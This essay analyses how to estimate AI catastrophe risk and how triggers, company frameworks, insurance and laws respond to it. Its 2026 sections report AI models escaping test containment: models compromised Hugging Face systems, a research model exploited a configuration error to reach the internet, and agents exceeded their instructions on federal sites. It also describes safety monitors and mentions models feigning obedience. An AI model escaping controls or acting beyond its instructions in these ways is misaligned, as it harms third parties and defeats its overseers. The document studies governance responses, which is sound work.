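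An analyst who relies on records will miss events that have never happened, whether or not anyone has imagined them. The essayist Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has. The name comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that people take the largest thing of any kind they have seen to be the largest there is. The American housing regulator made this mistake when it based its stress test on the worst regional slump on record. House prices then fell across the whole country.

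A team can't tell from writing scenarios how many events it has failed to imagine. After finishing 50, it might feel that it has covered the subject, while someone who had never tried might assume that much remained unknown. Carpenter and colleagues concede that their process could make analysts overconfident in this way.

### What an analyst misses without the stories

The simplest version of the paper's model comes from insurance. It adds up the losses from every catastrophe that has happened by time t:

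X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

A compound Poisson process models the total loss so far as the sum of the losses Z from each of the N(t) catastrophes that have occurred. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, so one catastrophe doesn't help predict when the next will come. If the rate is λ per year and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λξ per year.

Now suppose that an analyst who skips the stories has only a probability π of thinking of a particular kind of catastrophe anyway. On average, that analyst's estimate differs from the underwriters' by

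bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

A catastrophe with a frequency of 0.01 a year (once a century) and an average loss of $50 billion has an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year. If π is 0.2, the bias is −0.8 × $0.5 billion, so the analyst understates the risk by $0.4 billion a year. For ten separate risks of this size, the understatement is $4 billion a year.

The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. The variance of the yearly loss is λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss. If σ is also $50 billion, the variance is 0.01 × (2,500 + 2,500) = 50, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about $7.1 billion. The analyst who skips the stories arrives at a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of $3.2 billion. (One equation earlier in the paper has ξ where this formula has ξ². The squared version, from the paper's second lemma, is the standard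 one.)

This variation matters to whoever pays the claims. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would collect $10 billion over 20 years, but would have an 18% chance of facing at least one claim in that time, and claims would average $50 billion each.

However, the formula measures bias against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true frequency is 0.001 a year, making the true expected loss $0.05 billion. The underwriters' estimate of $0.5 billion is then $0.45 billion too high, while the analyst who skipped the stories, and counted $0.1 billion on average, is only $0.05 billion too high. Given these two estimates, the underwriters come closer only if the true expected loss is above $0.3 billion. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. Such speculation does help people notice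 dangers, but it can also make their estimates of those dangers less accurate.

The advantage also shrinks if people who don't take part get better at spotting dangers by themselves. In the paper's model, speculation is most valuable in the early rounds, and the agency should stop speculating when the next story's drawbacks are likely to outweigh its benefits.

### How one frightening estimate could lead to a ban

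The early rounds are also the most dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues use "hyperanxiety" to describe underwriters greatly overestimating a catastrophe's probability or cost. They imagine a regulator that prohibits or delays an AI system once its expected loss passes a set threshold.

Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year, and the agency averages the estimates from all rounds on the same kind of risk. Each earlier round put the expected loss at $0.5 billion. Then a horrifying story arrives, and the underwriters put the frequency at 11% a year instead of 1%, which raises that round's estimate to $5.5 billion. The effect on the average depends on when this happens:

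| Round with the inflated estimate | New average, per year | Does the regulator ban the system? |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | $3 billion | Yes |
| 5th | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| 20th | $0.75 billion | No |

A single mistake has more influence when there are few other estimates to dilute it. Speculation causes the overreaction in this case, because the analyst who skips the process has an 80% chance of never considering the story and so avoiding the mistake.

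But averaging also dilutes good warnings. If a new AI model really had raised the frequency to 11%, and the underwriters spotted this in the 20th round, the average would still be only $0.75 billion and the regulator would do nothing. An agency would need to decide whether a surprising estimate reflected panic or new evidence, because the formula treats both the same.

In the paper's more hopeful case, calm underwriters check the work of frightened writers. A writer describes a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a casual reader gives it a 1% chance per year, for an expected annual loss of $50 billion. The underwriters examine each step and put the annual chance at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss falls to $50 million, and the regulator has no reason to impose a ban. The underwriters have no stake in whether the story is believable because they didn't write it.

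For this to work, the underwriters' scepticism has to grow faster than the size of the disaster. If a writer makes the loss ten times larger and the underwriters cut the frequency by only half, the expected loss still rises fivefold. Carpenter and colleagues assume, but don't show, that underwriters will be more accurate about larger calamities. Larger disasters are rarer in many fields, but people who worry about extinction and people who don't disagree about whether this holds for AI, and how strongly. If the true chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, calm underwriters would have understated the risk a hundredfold.

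Detail can also make people less sceptical. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported asking one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned as many. The second group gave higher probabilities because the added cause made the story easier to believe. But the second event is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

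The proposal calls for stories with many causes, so underwriters will face this temptation every time. They also have to decide which events their estimate covers. A bomb on a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has practically no chance of happening, so a useful estimate has to cover a class of similar attacks, and two underwriters might define that class differently.

### What the underwriters would have to get right

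The model assumes that underwriters' mistakes average out to zero, making an estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. The 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that real mistakes don't average out. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', so at least one group erred in a consistent direction. More forecasts from the same people would not have corrected that error.

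Independence is also hard to arrange. An agency can keep its writers and underwriters apart, but both groups will read the same news and may share the same fears and blind spots. If neither group knows how hospitals use AI, the writers will leave out hospital failures and the underwriters won't notice the gap.

Underwriters' estimates may also resemble one another. According to the Treasury, many insurers use commercial terrorism models to answer its annual question. If most of them use the same few models, 20 answers may reflect only a few separate opinions. Averaging 20 estimates cuts the typical error by about 78% if their errors are independent, but by only about 28% if half of the variance in the errors comes from a shared source.

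Ordinary underwriters discover their mistakes when claims arrive. A motor insurer that misjudges young drivers will know within a year or two. But if one underwriter put the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another put it at 0.1%, even a century without one would not show which was right. The chance of such a century would be 37% on the first estimate and 90% on the second. AI would also have changed beyond recognition by then. Carpenter and colleagues accept that estimates cannot be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens, but their model treats this only as extra noise.

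They admit that the constant rate is also unrealistic. Attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, and a power failure can spread to transport and banking. They think the model could be adapted to allow for this.

Publishing a detailed scenario might also give ideas to a terrorist, or to an AI system trying to do something its overseers weren't watching for. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret, but then outsiders couldn't check the estimates or learn from them.

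The scenarios would have some value even if every estimate were wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison, makes it in a laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. As in a reverse stress test, a government could look for ways to interrupt each step. For instance, the AI company could detect the request, or the police could watch the laboratories.

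### What insurers did about AI

Underwriters in a government exercise lose nothing if they are wrong, but an insurer that sells cover too cheaply loses its own money. Real insurance prices might therefore be better evidence about AI risk than opinions. In 2025 and 2026, however, many insurers moved towards refusing to cover AI at all.

Some insurers offered cover for narrow risks. In 2025 Lloyd's of London introduced insurance against losses from AI "hallucinations", or false answers presented as fact, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The same year, the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The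 broadest removes a general liability policy's cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation caused by the technology.

The exclusions could affect many claims. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can "create content or responses". If a chatbot drafted the safety instructions for a machine that later injured someone, the insurer and the factory might well disagree about whether the policy applied.

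Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to let them use the standard exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many had adopted them. A lawyer it interviewed expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might instead cover AI for an extra charge, because customers who use AI every day would not want a policy that excluded it. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries that insurers' withdrawal will hold back the use of AI, and proposes four policies to help the United States develop a robust market for AI insurance.

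*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September report that found that most insurance policies don't mention AI and that the market is split over coverage. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when older policies might or might not have covered hacking, until insurers wrote exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies. A business whose policy doesn't mention AI may have to sue to find out whether it is covered. But clear exclusions don't necessarily solve the problem. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that in October the head of the insurance broker Marsh said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

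Insurers may have written these exclusions only because they can't set a price or because too many customers might claim at once, so the exclusions don't necessarily mean that insurers consider AI extremely dangerous. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 10 a year, costing $100 million, and will almost never have more than 20. If a single flaw would affect every customer, the insurer will probably pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive the second.

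Insurers have reason to fear the second case. The broker Aon warned in November that failures at major technology providers could cause losses throughout the industry (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Spreading customers across several AI companies may not prevent this, because research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that losses can be linked even when the providers are different (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). A simple count of policies would therefore understate an insurer's risk.

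Swift (2026) reports in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that existing policies are expected to absorb a few large AI losses before insurers treat AI as a separate kind of business. That would be an example of the Lucretius problem, because insurers would price a danger properly only after losing money to it. The losses they can already study are also the wrong kind for estimating a catastrophe. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study cited by *Insurance Journal*, but most concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

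*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes specialist insurers and start-ups filling the coverage gaps that exclusions leave. Trout works for one such start-up, though he completed the research before joining it.

Nuclear power is a precedent for insuring a risk that many American lawmakers and insurance executives considered uninsurable until 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act limited the industry's liability and set up a system of shared insurance. Today each site has $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 94 operating reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total cover to $16.1 billion.

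This arrangement worked without anyone agreeing on the odds of a meltdown, because the law capped what the industry could owe. But when the Treasury modelled an attack on a nuclear plant near New York, it estimated $241 billion of damage to other people's property, about 15 times the money available under the cap. AI developers could set up a similar pool, but it would have far fewer contributors because only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems.

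### What AI scenario exercises have found

Several groups have already written or acted out AI catastrophe scenarios, though without independent underwriters. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Carpenter and colleagues report that access to a language model made little difference to whether the plans were viable. This was useful evidence against alarm at the time, but it applied to 2023 models. By 2025, several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons. An agency that kept relying on the 2024 result would become complacent.

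Other exercises study how people behave. In 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. The organisers found that races between players were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Both findings are plausible, but the players were following rules written by people who already worried about AI races, so the game can't show how likely a real race is to end badly.

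*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has one ending in which AI wipes out humanity and another in which people slow AI development and keep control. The same team wrote the story and the forecasts behind it. They may have judged the odds well, but under the approach in *Dark Speculation*, someone else would have estimated them.

Governments are now planning their own exercises. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that finance ministers approved drills in October involving the most advanced AI models, with scenarios much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. There are no findings yet.

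The drills would be an inexpensive way to test the proposal. The organisers could give the scenarios to underwriters who had not helped write them, and ask each to estimate a frequency and a loss before they compared answers. They could also slip in a few scenarios that engineers knew to be impossible. If the underwriters gave those much the same odds as the rest, nobody should rely on their scepticism to prevent an overreaction.

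## Triggers and reversible measures for AI

Even if underwriters agreed on the odds of an AI catastrophe, someone would still have to decide how to respond to a warning, probably in a hurry and with a lot of money at stake. A trigger is an observable condition, set in advance, that starts or ends a stated measure, so people can make most of that decision earlier and under less pressure. A complete trigger specifies the sign to watch for, the level at which it counts, who decides, what they must do, and when they can stop.

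OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small reversible measure and its trigger. Automated monitors watch the company's most capable models during training. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If the teams can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

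The deadline helps prevent complacency, because nobody can keep a suspicious job running by asking for more study, which is what TEPCO's managers asked for before Fukushima. The narrow scope helps prevent overreaction, since a false alarm interrupts one job rather than all the company's research. But the published rule has no condition for restarting a paused job. The American swine flu programme of 1976 had a similar gap, because nobody had agreed what evidence would justify putting the vaccine into storage.

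### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described the general idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer must delay a model that has a dangerous capability until certain safeguards are in place.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model must reliably prevent determined users from getting that advice. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer that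 can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

People who disagree about the odds can both support a commitment to add safeguards only if tests show that a tripwire has been crossed. Suppose the tests cost $10 million and the safeguards $1 billion. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance that the tripwire will be crossed expects the commitment to cost $20 million. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost $610 million and considers that good value. Requiring the safeguards immediately would cost $1 billion on either view, and the sceptic would oppose it.

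It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices some equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes, such as having people work with a harmless microbe in a laboratory or simply testing the model's answers to biology questions.

Most tests are of the second kind, which can show that a weak model is safe but not that a stronger one is dangerous. A model that fails an easy biology exam almost certainly can't guide someone through making a weapon, but a model that passes might not be able to either. Once every new model passes the easy tests, the developer has to pay for harder ones or rely on judgement. Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire.

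By December, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest from companies and governments. The newsletter Transformer reported that another group of researchers had proposed much the same approach for public policy. Their blueprint matches possible developments, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with responses that governments could prepare in advance.

### How companies have rewritten their rules

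In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated a model's risks from low to critical after accounting for safeguards. It could release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. Anthropic promised in its policy from the same year to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind also discussed pausing in its 2024 framework, but left itself free to choose safeguards case by case.

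The commitments had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, so in effect it used the buffer.

Later versions gave the companies more discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, replaced the fixed ceilings with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For a model with critical capabilities, this requirement applies during development as well as after release. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had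 promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers in the lead, and promised regular public risk reports instead.

OpenAI's change became important on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards brought the rating down to medium before releasing such a model. Under the 2025 rules, it had to judge the safeguards sufficient, a standard that could be just as strict but is much harder for outsiders to check.

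That summer, OpenAI required stronger barriers between its research computers and the internet, and extended its monitoring to all training that used tools, for models above a certain capability. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

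### The decisions of 2026

Four decisions in 2026 show how triggers worked in practice:

| Decision | Sign | Who decided | Cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows training, July–August | Its models attacked another company; Astra might be "critical" | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, other delays | Jobs restarted as they met new security rules |
| OpenAI pauses its top models, 20 September–1 October | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days of training and testing | OpenAI fixed the gap |
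| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI | A planned October release | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |
| Anthropic declares its research-speed threshold met, November | Expected acceleration | Anthropic | Unclear | Nothing yet |

The first slowdown followed an accident during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, and let each job restart once it was secure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays", but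 gave no dollar figure.

Restarting jobs one by one was a sensible way to limit an expensive pause. OpenAI put safety research near the front of the queue, so the pause did less damage to the work most likely to fix the problem.

The reason for the September pause was less clear to outsiders. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked it to the company's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a different account. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the pause had begun on 20 September, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The public therefore didn't know for almost eight weeks what had prompted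 the pause.

OpenAI's stated condition for resuming was also vague. It told reporters it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, three days before it resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The paper admitted that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

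By November, OpenAI was training its research models without live internet access and using teams of its own models to attack the barriers. If a model gets online, the system now pauses the work automatically, and staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use them, and another before release.

This was OpenAI's second containment failure in about three months. Perhaps the repairs after the Hugging Face incident were inadequate, or perhaps better monitors caught a smaller escape that the company would previously have missed. Either way, an 11-day pause to fix a demonstrated fault doesn't look like an overreaction. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

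OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra even though nothing had escaped. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company announced the delay a day before AI executives met President Trump, which may have influenced the timing. OpenAI didn't publish the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether it was too high or too low. But a delay is easier to reverse than a release, especially if users would have built the model into their products.

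### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress in AI. A company whose models improve twice as fast has half as much time to notice a danger and prepare for it.

Both Anthropic and its reviewers have had trouble with the threshold. Anthropic's first risk report of 2026 put the risk from automated research at "very low", but METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this. By the second report, in August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks no longer separated strong models from stronger ones, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

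The public version of that report said that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It was accurate to call that "less than two", but "about two" would have been more informative.

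METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also spent 11 weeks on a wider investigation, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

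An exact threshold is of limited use when the measurement is this rough. Suppose the threshold is 2, the estimate is 1.97, and the true figure has a 95% chance of being within 0.9 of the estimate. The chance that the true figure has crossed the threshold is then about 47%, yet a rule based only on the estimate would not trigger. If missing a real crossing would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the rule should trigger once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 in 11, which here happens at an estimate of about 1.4.

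On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share offering that the threshold had been met. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, which its policy would also have allowed.

Acting on a forecast avoids the main weakness of a tripwire, which is that the danger may arrive before the evidence does. It also gives the company more freedom to choose when to act. Anthropic had conflicting motives. The extra obligations under its safety rule gave it a reason to deny that progress was so fast, while its prospectus gave it a reason to admit it, since investors like progress and can sue over risks that a company hid. Declaring a threshold met reduces risk only if the company then does something it would otherwise have put off.

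### What the law counts as catastrophic

Company rules bind only the companies that write them. Legislators have started setting thresholds too, with very different consequences:

| | What counts | What follows | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Safety plans and incident reports | Complacency |
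| **New York's RAISE Act, as first passed** | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No release if the risk is "unreasonable" | Overreaction |
| **EU code of practice** | Risk levels that each developer defines | The developer holds back or withdraws the model | Complacency |
| **Anthropic's leaked bill** | An imminent catastrophic risk, shown in court | The government can block the model | Complacency |

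The figures in California's law are low compared with the million deaths or $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used in their survey. A low threshold makes sense because the law's requirements are light. Large developers mostly have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law's weakness is that officials who receive an alarming report can't use it to stop the model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that might be worth $2 trillion.

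None of these definitions specifies a probability. California's definition covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, which is as open to interpretation as the "high risk" in the WHO's new definition of a pandemic emergency.

New York's legislature originally went further than California's and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A nervous developer might have read "unreasonable" as covering harmless models, and an aggressive prosecutor could have encouraged that reading. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law, although developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Those changes removed most of the danger of overreaction and left New York's law with much the same weakness as California's.

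The European code covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs it must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, leave a margin for error, and hold back a model that exceeds the acceptable levels. On paper, the code comes closest to a complete trigger. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties and allows large fines. But the developer proposes its own levels and has reason to make them lenient. The code could burden some models that pose little danger, because the Act presumes a systemic risk from any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American laws' threshold.

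Companies have started to combine these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the European one, and it defines systemic risk using California's figures of 50 and $1 billion, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally, and the Hugging Face attack and the September escape both happened before the models were released.

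Anthropic's bill would have set the highest threshold for blocking a model, requiring the government to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported this requirement in October 2026, after Politico published the confidential draft. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate passage that would have overridden some state laws.

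A court test protects against a president who wants to punish a company, or a panic like the one Lind feared. But suppose a judge took "imminent" to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not. The hypothetical $1 billion pause is worth its cost at a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, but this judge would refuse it even at 49%. Courts could reduce the problem by accepting weaker evidence for shorter orders. An American federal judge can already issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, and it normally lapses within 14 days. A similar order for AI would give the government two weeks to make a stronger case.

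Governments can also go to court after an incident. EconoTimes reports that in November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from tests, and asked the court to require safeguards. The lawsuit came too late to prevent those escapes, but well before any harm on the scale of 50 deaths.

### Triggers that come too late or never go away

A trigger is useless if the danger arrives first. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* supported an international treaty based on if-then commitments, and a critic compared the plan to a "race to the brink" in the hope of stopping there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers have already passed that point. In 2020, many people would have agreed to a pause if an AI system showed signs of deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both,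 or something close to it, and development has continued.

This is a strong point against treating triggers as a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the 2020 triggers would have been good ones. People also learn from the first examples. A model that feigns obedience in a laboratory is worrying, but if it can't yet do much harm, it is less dangerous than people might have assumed in 2020. Before developers discard a sign that once seemed alarming, they should publish an explanation of why it no longer does.

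Delays in testing matter more when models improve faster. If the rate of improvement doubles, a company that tests every six months will see as much progress between tests as it used to see in a year. It could instead schedule tests by progress, for example after every fixed increase in computing power or benchmark scores.

Another way to deal with late warning signs is to make developers show that a model is safe before they release it. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, described this as one of two ways to act before the evidence is complete. Other frameworks bring in safeguards when new evidence of danger appears. Requiring proof of safety doesn't depend on a warning, but it can block a harmless model because nobody knows how to prove it harmless. OpenAI's safety documentation is a step towards this requirement, for training as well as release.

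Companies can also change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects any leading developer to modify or ignore a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses no threshold. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it shouldn't count, because otherwise the commitment adds little to the judgement they would make at the time.

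Some changes to a company's AI rules are improvements, though. The American housing regulator's stress test failed partly because nobody updated it. A company could agree that stricter rules take effect immediately, but that looser ones wait, say, six months and don't apply to models it has already begun training. It could then update its rules from experience without rewriting one so that a particular product passes.

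In all four of the 2026 decisions, the developer judged itself. The federal government showed little wish to take over. In September, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes", telling reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." Under the White House accord, six companies are to hire outside auditors, but auditors can be prevented from publishing the evidence behind their conclusions. METR could publish its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors. A government auditor with a legal right to see that evidence could check the conclusions without making the evidence public.

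Auditors should check the safeguards as well as the models, because an if-then commitment gives no protection if its safeguard has stopped working unnoticed by the time the trigger occurs. According to the August risk report, a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for 11 months before Anthropic noticed.

A company that pauses alone may also lose ground to its rivals, as OpenAI says it did. Its latest proposal would require every leading developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. If they all stopped at the same point, none would fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the exact threshold. Competitors would therefore have to agree on that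 threshold, which is the most contentious part. They would also need a way to detect cheating, including by developers in other countries.

Overreaction is a greater worry than complacency once governments hold emergency powers, because emergency measures often outlast the emergency. The national emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. American law requires presidents to renew such declarations every year, but renewal had become a formality. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years, as planned. An expiry date works best when an extension requires a new vote and new evidence, and when the people asking for it have to show what the measure has achieved so far.

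Expiry dates also make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. If the $1 billion pause lasts a year, two weeks of it cost about $40 million. Even if two weeks has only a 1-in-10 chance of being long enough to find and fix the fault, the short pause breaks even at a 0.04% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, compared with 0.1% for a full year that is certain to work.

Before taking a longer measure, the decision-maker can wait for independent confirmation. In the earlier example of missile warnings, a second, independent alarm raised the chance of a real attack from 1% to 91%. Suppose an AI company's alarms are equally reliable and a real escape would cost $1 billion. After one alarm, the expected loss is $10 million, which justifies stopping a job for a day at a cost of $100,000 but not halting all training for a month at a cost of $500 million. A second alarm from a different kind of monitor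 would raise the expected loss to $910 million, which justifies the month-long halt if it would prevent the loss.

A company can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but it can't recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights. Publishing weights should therefore require stronger evidence of safety than releasing a model through a service that the developer can switch off.

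### Measures that pay off without a warning

Some precautions need no trigger because they are useful whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, develop this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favour resilience, making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Limiting AI to a few companies could make a failure at one of them more damaging, and it works only until someone else builds the same thing. Securing a hospital's computers, by contrast, makes the hospital harder to attack no matter who built the attacker's model.

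The cost-loss rule makes the advantage clear. If a measure costs C and brings ordinary benefits worth B even without a catastrophe, its threshold becomes

p > (C − B) / (e × L)

where e is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss. Suppose a $1 billion programme to repair old hospital and power-grid software would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion cyber-catastrophe. If that were its only benefit, it would break even at a 1% chance. If it also prevented $900 million of damage from ordinary hackers, it would break even at 0.1%. If it prevented more than $1 billion, it would be worth buying even for someone who was certain that the catastrophe could never happen.

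OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for much the same work, including fixes for insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help people repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. OpenAI sells the tools that defenders would use, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. But criminals were exploiting these weaknesses long before AI agents existed.

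The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats resilience as a layer of protection for when other safeguards fail. Its examples include stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. Disease surveillance and spare vaccine capacity are also forms of resilience.

Resilience can still become an excuse for overspending, because almost any public project makes society a little stronger. An agency should have to estimate the ordinary benefits separately, from records of past outages, epidemics or attacks, and not use a huge imagined loss to justify any cost those benefits don't cover. It should also identify which catastrophes the measure would help with. Backup generators and paper records would keep a hospital open during a cloud failure, but they would do little against an AI system that could defeat every human defence. Anyone who considers such a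 system a serious possibility therefore has reason to want working triggers in place during training, before the system exists.
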